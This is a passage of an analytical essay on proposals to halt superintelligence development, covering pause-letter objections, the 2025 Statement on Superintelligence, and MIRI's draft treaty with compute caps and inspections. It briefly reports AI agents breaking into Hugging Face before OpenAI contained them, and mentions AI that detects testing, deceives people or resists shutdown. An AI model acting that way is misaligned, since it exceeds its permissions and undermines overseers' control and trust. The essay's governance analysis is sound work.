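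Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that small errors grow once a system has many more options, just as a taste for sweetness did no harm until people had factories that made sugar. They can also point out that tests on weak systems reveal little about a system that can tell when it is being tested. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their view that training produces behaviour nobody asked for. But OpenAI later found and contained the agents involved, and the agents' conduct does not show that a stronger system would pursue goals fatal to people. That outcome is plausible, but nobody has shown it to be nearly certain.

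A ban could still be justified despite that doubt, because many governments would think it worth doing a great deal to avoid even a 15% chance of extinction, the figure that Roussel and colleagues assume for a race. The doubt weakens the case for the proposed enforcement more, because risking nuclear war quickly becomes harder to justify as the estimate falls. Rival officials who reject this step will also think that a country renouncing superintelligence because of it is naive, or suspect that its leaders do not believe it either.

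### The less careful catch up

Bill Gates declined to sign the 2023 letter because he did not think that asking "one particular group to pause solves the challenges". His remark reflects the most common objection to a pause, which is that companies that care about safety would comply and lose their lead to those that care less. The American Enterprise Institute's warning about China applies the same argument to countries. A government that expects to fall behind may also drop its safety rules to catch up.

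Stop AI's members reply that all the leading companies are American, so an American ban would halt the most advanced work, at least for a time. This argument was more convincing when foreign models were further behind, and a ban would not erase the methods that American researchers have already published. Stop AI also cites a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 67% of Americans favoured limits on powerful models even at the risk of falling behind China. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and few had probably thought much about what falling behind would mean.

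PauseAI's proposal relies on tracking the most advanced chips. A few firms make them, so governments could see where the chips went by monitoring those firms. This would slow a rival that needed foreign chips, as long as the governments that control the supply worked together. It would do less against a country with its own chip industry or a large stock of chips already in its data centres.

Yudkowsky replies that nobody can gain an advantage from a machine that kills its owner. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, similarly writes that "all governments should be able to agree", in principle, on a ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky's reply would settle the matter if Beijing and Washington both believed it. But a government that thinks it can control superintelligence, or doubts that anyone can build it soon, still sees something to gain, or at least no harm in letting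 its rival stop. The campaigners therefore need to persuade foreign officials of the danger before asking their own governments to stop alone. Stop AI trusts that the Chinese and Russian publics will share its fears, but admits that it is still looking for contacts there.

### A sudden jump after the pause

The other main objection is that a pause could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. While training is halted, researchers keep improving their methods and factories keep producing chips. Once the pause ends, or somebody breaks it, a developer can use all the accumulated computing power at once. Writers on AI call this unused capacity an overhang. Gradual progress lets engineers and regulators learn from a series of slightly stronger systems, which a sudden jump would skip.

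If the largest training run a company could afford grows fourfold a year, and keeps growing at the same rate during a pause, a six-month halt would allow a twofold jump at the end, which is hardly alarming. Two years would allow a sixteenfold jump, and ten years a jump of about a millionfold. Better training methods would make the jump larger. So the objection is weak against the 2023 letter and much stronger against the long halt Yudkowsky wants.

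A pause would slow the growth in chips, since investors would buy fewer for training runs that the law forbids. Chips would still accumulate for other uses, such as running existing models for customers. Yudkowsky would shut down the large clusters and keep lowering the limit on compute. PauseAI suggests limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving chips. These measures answer the objection only by extending a ban on some training runs to much of computer science and the semiconductor industry, and a wider ban gives every government more reasons to cheat. Resuming gradually, with an agency approving each larger run, would require fewer restrictions, but it assumes that the agency can still enforce its rules after competition resumes. PauseAI itself warns that a pause "can backfire if it is not done properly".

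### Who would accept a national pause

Some of the campaigners would welcome one country stopping first. None of them thinks that one country is enough.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | One country alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, in Wired | Research on the most dangerous self-replicating technologies | No end date | Praised a unilateral American example, but hoped for agreement among all people |
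| Future of Life Institute letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Does not settle it; asks for "all key actors" |
| Yudkowsky | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Could begin in the United States, but must become worldwide |
| PauseAI | Training above the GPT-4 level | Until safe and under democratic control | Yes, but not for long |
| Stop AI | General-purpose AI | Permanently | Yes, with the United States first |

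Stop AI most clearly supports a unilateral halt. Its members plan to stop the work in the United States and then turn to China and Russia, without waiting for either government to promise anything. PauseAI's proposal says individual countries "can and should" pause right now, and names the United States and California in particular. But PauseAI's *Theory of Change* concedes that the group does not expect any single country to do so, because the incentives to continue are too strong, so it seeks an international treaty instead. MIRI has also drafted an international treaty, which would start with a coalition led by the United States and China.

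PauseAI's compromise is for one country to stop briefly while diplomats seek a treaty. Although its documents do not spell this out, the leading country would risk only a few months of its lead if it stopped for a fixed period, let inspectors in and announced when it would resume work if no rival made a matching promise. A rival would have time to check the halt and a reason to respond before the deadline, but it might use those months to catch up instead.

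## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, two and a half years after its pause letter. In one sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" lasting until two conditions are met: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement drops the letter's six-month period and comparison with GPT-4, and does not specify who should impose the prohibition.

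The statement's short preamble welcomes AI tools for health and prosperity, then notes that many leading companies say they will build AI in the coming decade that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It lists concerns ranging from the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity to national security risks and human extinction. Its stated purpose is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. A politician who privately fears superintelligence may stay quiet for years if he thinks he is alone, and a public list of names could change his mind.

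The institute's launch release, now on its website as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence more loosely than the preamble does, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. An AI that beat every human at 60% of tasks would meet the release's definition but not the preamble's. In Fortune's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, Nolan (2025) described AI that outperforms the whole of humanity, which is much harder than outperforming each person separately.

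### Who signed

The news agency AFP, in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, and Nolan counted more than 1,000. By the end of the month the total was almost 65,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By late July 2026 the Statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. On those figures, about nine in ten signatories signed in the first ten days. The current total is uncertain, because the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters appears to give 134,015 for the same Statement.

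The political range is wide. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, copied out the ten names at the top of the list:

- the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell;
- the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson;
- Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster;
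- Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman;
- Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama.

Other signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was an early supporter of Trump. Most of the politicians who signed had left office, but Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, was a sitting member of Congress.

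Mullen and Rice are the most useful signatories for campaigners answering the objection about China. Both advised presidents on how to deal with rival powers, so critics cannot easily accuse them of not having considered it. But neither can commit the United States to anything, and a Chinese analyst would learn more from a serving official.

The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign the 2025 statement. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask for a law. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current staff members at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, none of them corporate leaders. It lists nobody at Meta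 or xAI, although the October newsletter had mentioned researchers from Meta.

Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese company Z.ai, developer of the GLM models, was the only chief executive from the eight companies in that comparison to sign. The institute found no signatories at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Its newsletter also lists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as a signatory, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now directs a Tsinghua institute. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao in a semi-official role as well, among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes.

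The three prominent Chinese signatories show that Westerners are not the only people who want a ban, though three names do not amount to Chinese support. A distrustful American could say that Z.ai trails the leading American companies and would gain if they stopped, but that would not explain why Yao signed, since he runs no rival company.

### Who would judge a scientific consensus

No institution can currently certify a scientific consensus on superintelligence, and the signatories did not propose one. Anyone creating such an institution would have to decide which scientists count. Researchers inside the companies know the newest systems best, but their salaries and shares depend on building the next ones. Academics are more independent but often cannot examine unreleased models. In the poll the institute published with the Statement, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning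 supported unrestricted development, a larger share than in any other group. That subgroup was probably small, but its answers suggest that panels of practitioners and of outside critics could reach opposite conclusions.

The word "broad" also needs a numerical threshold. If agreement from 70% of the chosen scientists were enough, a company might reach it by hiring or funding some of the doubters. If the threshold were 95%, a small group of committed pessimists could keep the prohibition in place permanently.

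The scientists must also agree that development *will* be safe, which is a stronger claim than that it *can* be. A proven method for controlling superintelligence would show that safe development is possible. To agree that development will be safe, scientists would also have to trust developers to follow that method under commercial or military pressure. American scientists might trust an American laboratory to do so and still have no idea how a Chinese one would behave.

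The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, may be the closest thing to a panel of judges that both sides could accept. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Bengio and Russell signed its latest declaration. All four had already signed the Statement, so a company waiting for permission to build superintelligence could fairly complain that they had made up their minds.

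The scientific condition has not yet been met. At a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and no practical way to do so. Bengio wrote in his note for the launch that scientists must still work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people".

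### The poll

The institute commissioned a survey to show that the American public had not consented. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the pollster Bryson Gillette, describes online interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The margin of error of 2.2 percentage points covers random sampling error but not the effect of question wording.

Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI", defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many AI researchers expect AI to go from expert-level to superhuman in perhaps months or weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks" while proponents promise enormous benefits. They then rated reasons for and against building it.

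Their answers on superhuman AI break down as follows:

| Position | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The institute adds the top two rows to get its headline figure of 64%. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports them separately. (The newsletter's publisher receives money from the institute.) Separate figures are better because people in the first row reject superintelligence under any conditions, and only those in the second want something like the Statement.

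Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure covers everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", so it includes the undecided and the roughly 11% who were happy to leave development to ordinary business.

While 66% of respondents called possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to build it. Opposition was 72% among people who scored well on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do, compared with 49% among low scorers. But the test covered AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down, so people already worried about these things were more likely to score well.

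The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the survey as the first large public survey, to the institute's knowledge, of American attitudes to developing this kind of AI. In an earlier, smaller YouGov survey of 1,118 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 63% wanted rules to prevent superintelligence altogether, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. The similar totals suggest that the opposition is real, at least among Americans.

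### When one public agrees and another does not

The signatories did not specify whose public must agree. If each country decides for itself, Americans could approve superintelligence while most Indians or Nigerians opposed it, and an accident would kill Indians and Nigerians anyway. If every country's public must agree, any one of them has a veto. If everyone is counted together, a large country can outvote a smaller one. For example, with about 340 million Americans and 1.4 billion Chinese people, 40% approval in the United States and 80% in China would give a combined approval of 72%. Most Americans would be overruled without knowing that their opinions had been pooled with China's.

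Public support would be hard to measure fairly. American officials would not trust a survey from a country whose government controls the press, and Chinese officials could reply that American companies can sway opinion with heavy advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, remembers colleagues saying "We need to sell the public on AGI" so that people would not stop them from building it. A law could require a referendum or a vote in parliament, which are both easier to verify than public opinion, but the Statement requires neither.

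When asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, Americans in the institute's survey ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies. They might therefore accept some outside influence.

### Whether it is a ban

Stuart Russell wrote in his launch note, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described the Statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. But another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it", and the title of the institute's newsletter included "Ban".

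Russell has a point, since many industries must show that a product is safe before they sell it. But a drug company can develop a medicine and test it on volunteers before a regulator decides whether to approve it. The Statement would prohibit even the development of superintelligence, so evidence of its safety would have to come from theory or from weaker systems. Nobody yet knows how to meet that standard, so the prohibition is in practice a ban, and its signatories would do better to call it one. Otherwise, a foreign government would hear Russell describe a safety rule and Tegmark describe a ban, and could believe whichever fit its suspicions.

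Signatories' personal notes make the conditions harder to interpret. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If so, no scientific consensus could ever justify lifting the prohibition. Johnnie Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence completely unnecessary. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence".

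Some other signatories seem to want less than the statement they signed. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, would hold the technology back until "developers and their funders know" that it cannot escape human control. That leaves the judgement to the companies, and his word "unleashed" could allow them to build superintelligence as long as they kept it contained. Walter Kim, an evangelical leader, asks for "clear and morally informed parameters". Don Beyer asks developers and policymakers to consider the danger, which almost any politician could agree to.

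Tristan Harris, a campaigner on technology and society, was one of the few to mention foreign governments. He hopes the leaders of the United States and China are listening, and thinks the two countries can reach agreements when both recognise the stakes. As evidence, he points to Xi Jinping's understanding with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

### A government that adopted the Statement alone

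Neither condition for lifting the prohibition depends on what other countries do. A government that copied the sentence into law would have to maintain its ban while a rival trained larger and larger models. Even proof that the rival was a year from superintelligence would not be a legal ground for resuming development, so the government could resume only by repealing the law.

The Statement has no reciprocity condition, which makes it more credible in one respect. Under such a condition, a state could accuse its rival of cheating and resume development, and rivals know that such accusations are easy to make. A government bound by the Statement would not have that excuse. But it would also have no way to check on its rival or respond to a violation, and a planner in Beijing could reasonably conclude that an American president who accepted those terms was naive.

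An international panel of judges with Chinese members would reassure China by giving it a say in when American companies could resume work, but it would probably sink the bill in Congress. The bill would pass more easily with an all-American panel, but that wouldn't reassure anyone abroad.

How much the government gave up would depend on how close superintelligence was. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as covering only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. The Statement's loudest critics do not expect that to be possible within a few years, so he argues that, on their own view, a reasonable version of the law would hardly affect AI development in the meantime. If so, adopting it early would do little to show that the government was serious. A rival would find out only when a company was ready to start a training run that the law forbade, which might be too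 late to respond.

### The objection that a ban concentrates power

The most serious published criticism came from Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House earlier in 2025. Mowshowitz records the social media exchange that followed. Ball argued that unless the whole world coordinates, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. He argued that an effective prohibition would therefore need what Mowshowitz summarises as a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which Ball considered a bad outcome in itself. He said people enjoy signing the Statement because it spares them the details of a policy that "would not feel nice to sign".

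Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Other officials had already rejected the Statement's premises. Transformer notes that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI, and that David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

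Several people answered Ball. The blogger Scott Alexander defended declaring a value first and working out the plan later, and asked why even Ball's version of enforcement would be worse than doing nothing. A commenter named Simeon argued that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that other designs could be as safe with less centralisation. Mowshowitz replied that building superintelligence as soon as possible does not "feel like a nice policy to sign" either.

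Ball is right that enforcement would have to be unusually strict. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived North Korea's nuclear weapons, but if the signatories are right about the danger, a ban on superintelligence might not survive a single failure. Whether strict enforcement requires unchecked power depends mostly on how many people could break the ban. As long as frontier training needs huge data centres, inspectors can leave most people alone. If ordinary equipment became enough for frontier training, inspectors would have to monitor that too, and Ball's fear would become realistic.

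Building superintelligence would also concentrate power. In the institute's survey, 65% of respondents gave the concentration of power in its creators' hands as a good reason not to develop it. Ball would need to show that an inspectorate answerable to many governments is more dangerous than one company or state that controls a superintelligence. He did not show that in the exchange, though his opponents did not design an inspectorate.

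Ball objected more to the condition for lifting the ban than to the ban itself. He told Alexander that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to waiting for proof of safety because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the condition was there to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet.

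### The definition, the impossible standard and the charge of hype

Critics also complained that nobody had said how a moratorium would work, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* records as the main point of Ball's side. Tegmark answered that reformers were right to oppose child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to enforce.

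The comparison works only for the early stage of a campaign. A parliament that set the working age at ten could later raise it to fourteen, but if it set the line for superintelligence too high, it might not be able to correct the mistake. Inspectors can also see a child in a factory, whereas officials would have to judge before a training run starts whether it will produce superintelligence.

A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology, "from fire to the printing press", had ever met the two conditions. The reader argued that new technologies usually alarm the public, so the prohibition would last until secret military work or visible progress in China made it pointless. I think this is a strong objection to the demand for public buy-in but a weaker one to the demand for scientific consensus, because the makers of the printing press never said that it might kill everyone.

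Some sceptics think that warnings about superintelligence advertise for the companies by treating a speculative product as nearly finished. The signatory in Asia Times answers that superintelligence "isn't just hype", because companies have made it a strategic goal and invested hundreds of billions of dollars in it. That shows the companies are serious about trying, not that they will succeed. Trying may be enough to justify a ban, because a narrowly drawn prohibition would stop nothing of value if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

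The letters can also damage their own cause. Mowshowitz did not sign the 2023 pause letter but welcomed it. He now considers that a mistake, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause. The press quickly linked the 2025 statement to the pause letter, as in The Decoder's headline *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

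### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 the institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, by a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups. It covers much more than superintelligence. Its signatories want AI systems to identify themselves as artificial and avoid making people addicted, and they want people to have power over their personal data. They also oppose legal personhood for AI and the design of systems that would deserve it. The 2025 Statement includes conditions for lifting its prohibition, but the declaration includes none for this rule.

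A country could adopt most of these rules alone without much risk. For example, rivals would gain no military advantage from chatbots that pretend to be human. The institute's short summary of the Declaration mentions neither superintelligence nor a prohibition, so it does not show whether the whole coalition supports the ban. The institute still lists the Statement beside the Declaration, with both conditions unchanged.

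## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. It is probably the most detailed published account of what renunciation would require. The treaty includes an inspectorate of the kind that Dean Ball feared but his opponents never designed. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence had asked for a prohibition but left its enforcement to others.

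All four belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, and they start from Yudkowsky and Soares's view that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They add that a government that puts the risk at only 10% should reach the same conclusion. A preliminary version is on the book's website as MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Members of both houses of Congress had asked the institute for concrete proposals. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published their main argument, without the articles, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. They call their numbers guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

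### What members would promise

Under Article I, each member would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to stop anyone else from doing so on its territory. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, so members would also give up activities that "materially advance toward ASI". They would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in countries outside the agreement. By comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty only requires the nuclear powers not to help other countries get the bomb.

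The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a system for that ability, so Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are building. In practice, the training limits therefore serve as the definition. A government that broke them to build a chatbot would face the same accusation as one that falsely called its superintelligence project a chatbot.

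### The council and the other members

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block any decision. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, oversee training and maintain the lists of permitted methods. Its director-general could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

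Other members would have little say. They could recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and sometimes join the council's discussions, but the council could amend the treaty without their votes. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI and would keep decisions fast.

The draft has no article on accession. States would join to avoid the restrictions on non-members. Only members could own or operate AI chips above the permitted scale. Applications to buy chips would be presumed approved for members and presumed denied for outsiders. Exporting ordinary chips made on 28-nanometre or finer processes to outsiders, including the processors in most phones, would also need authorisation. Scher and colleagues expect that Washington and Beijing together could bring in nearly every other state, using sanctions where necessary.

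Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would not accept it as a separate member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The limits on training and chips

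The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 is a data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, which the draft uses to state chip speeds.

| Limit | What it applies to | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Banned |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of an existing model | Banned |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
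| 16 H100-equivalents | Chips in one place or on one network | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its training code, data and compute estimate. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, would then have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could request copies of the model during training. A French hospital training a model of this size would need signatures from both superpowers, unless the technical body had granted an exception for medical work.

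Arms-control treaties have used numerical caps before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A number leaves less room for argument than a word like "dangerous". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already applied the idea to AI in a draft moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

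The draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that many models already in use exceed. Its drafters estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Owners could keep running these models but could not train them much further. The American bill of September 2026 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^25.

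### What sixteen chips can do

The largest cluster that anyone could run without monitoring would have sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work at 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed of each to about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, and that they are busy half the time:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

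10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63.2 million seconds ≈ 2 years

The figure of 2 × 10^15 operations a second is correct for 8-bit work. At 16-bit precision, the same cluster would need two weeks and four years. Developers could not hide compute by using lower precision, because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full.

At 8-bit speed, the cluster would need about eight years to match the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, so training a new model from scratch on it poses little threat. Further training of an existing model is a greater concern, because some developers have released strong models for anyone to download, and sixteen chips would reach the 10^23 limit on further training in about ten weeks. That run would require approval, but nobody would be monitoring the chips.

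Pooling clusters is another way around the limit. A hundred such clusters would cost about $50 million and could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a week. The draft therefore treats chips that are networked to work together as a single cluster, and bans research into training methods that would work across scattered sites.

A large monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s could break the ban much faster, passing 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving such centres in place makes it easier for a country to break out of the agreement, but they accept the risk so that people can keep using today's AI. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time needed to build superintelligence to a decade or more.

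### Finding the chips

Each government would have to find every cluster above the limit on its territory and convince other members that it had hidden none. The search would start with compulsory reporting and the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Satellites can spot large data centres by their substations and waste heat. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw seven megawatts before cooling. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a data centre. For smaller clusters, police would rely more on informants, sting operations and purchases of unwanted chips.

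Scher and colleagues expect members to register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years. But Article V gives every member only 120 days to register all its clusters, so on that timetable even an honest government would miss the deadline. A suspicious rival could present the delay as cheating. Negotiators could easily fix this by setting separate deadlines for different cluster sizes, an option Scher and colleagues mention.

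Smuggling is harder to deal with. They estimate that traffickers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If officials missed just 1,000 of them, those chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. It is unclear whether intelligence agencies could reliably find a cluster of that size. But the same chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster could break the treaty long before it could match the largest American projects.

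New chips are easier to follow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre and check what it was doing there. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model for users), so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing inference. If inspectors could not verify a chip's use, its owner would have to switch it off.

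*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such methods, covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. It also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which could matter if training needed less compute.

### Whether better algorithms would defeat the limits

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the largest safe cluster would shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to about five after one year and to one after two and a half.

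The next table starts from DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The threefold rate is the historical trend, and the two slower rates are invented to show what a ban on research might achieve.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until an R1-level model needs 10^24 FLOP | Years until it needs 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 | 14.8 |
| 1.1-fold | 14.5 | 63 |

On the historical trend, a developer could have trained a model as capable as DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, within the 10^24 limit by about the spring of 2026. The technical body could lower the limits, but it could not keep lowering them forever without monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

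The compute limits therefore cannot last for decades unless research slows sharply. Article VIII would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips and ways to make them. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal.

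Even a strict ban might fail after a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. They also admit that their agreement would fail if a different approach to AI succeeded with few chips. The plan is strongest if governments adopt it early and progress keeps depending on large amounts of compute.

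### Whether governments could check a research ban

Research is easier to hide than a data centre, so Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that few people can advance the technology. They count 2,708 contributors listed for six companies' models and estimate that all the leading companies together have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people and track their job changes. They could also place auditors in former AI companies and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

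Paying experts to avoid dangerous work has precedents. In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center began funding peaceful work for nuclear scientists from the former Soviet Union. But the pool of potential AI researchers is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences. American courts might also strike down a ban on publishing. The US government treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech.

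*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from this draft and examines how governments could check compliance. Inspectors benefit from the fact that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently push the frontier. But the paper expects AI systems to automate much of the research, which would weaken interviews and whistleblowing because an AI system has no former colleagues for inspectors to question. Monitoring what existing models do would then matter more. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance the research substantially, and admitted that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Research bans would probably deter most companies and universities, but they could not assure Washington that a small team in a Chinese military laboratory had stopped, or assure Beijing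 that an American team had.

### Inspection or espionage

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said of Chinese compliance, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is too pessimistic about large data centres, which satellites can see and inspectors can enter. His objection is stronger for small clusters and research.

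Inspection would also expose secrets, because each superpower's inspectors would see the other's training code. Washington already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allowed American surveillance. Chinese officials who fear spying through a chatbot are unlikely to welcome American inspectors in their data centres.

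Cold War inspections were less intrusive in one respect than AI inspections would be. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile plant and x-ray some of them without entering the plant. AI inspectors would have to learn something about the calculations inside the chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to remove data and would require their access to be logged, but its technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. Sharing the information this way would reassure those two governments more than others.

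Military and intelligence sites would get lighter physical inspection and more automated checks. Neither defence ministry would be likely to sign without this concession, but a state that wanted to cheat would choose those sites. Offering asylum to foreign whistleblowers would create another grievance, since Beijing could call it recruiting spies.

The council's veto is the treaty's most serious weakness. A member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must give access within 24 hours. But the council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. The other country would learn something from the refusal, but it would still have to rely on its own spies, much as it does now. Burdensome inspections make a renunciation credible only if the inspected state cannot refuse them when another country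 suspects a violation.

### Six months, and the price of a deal

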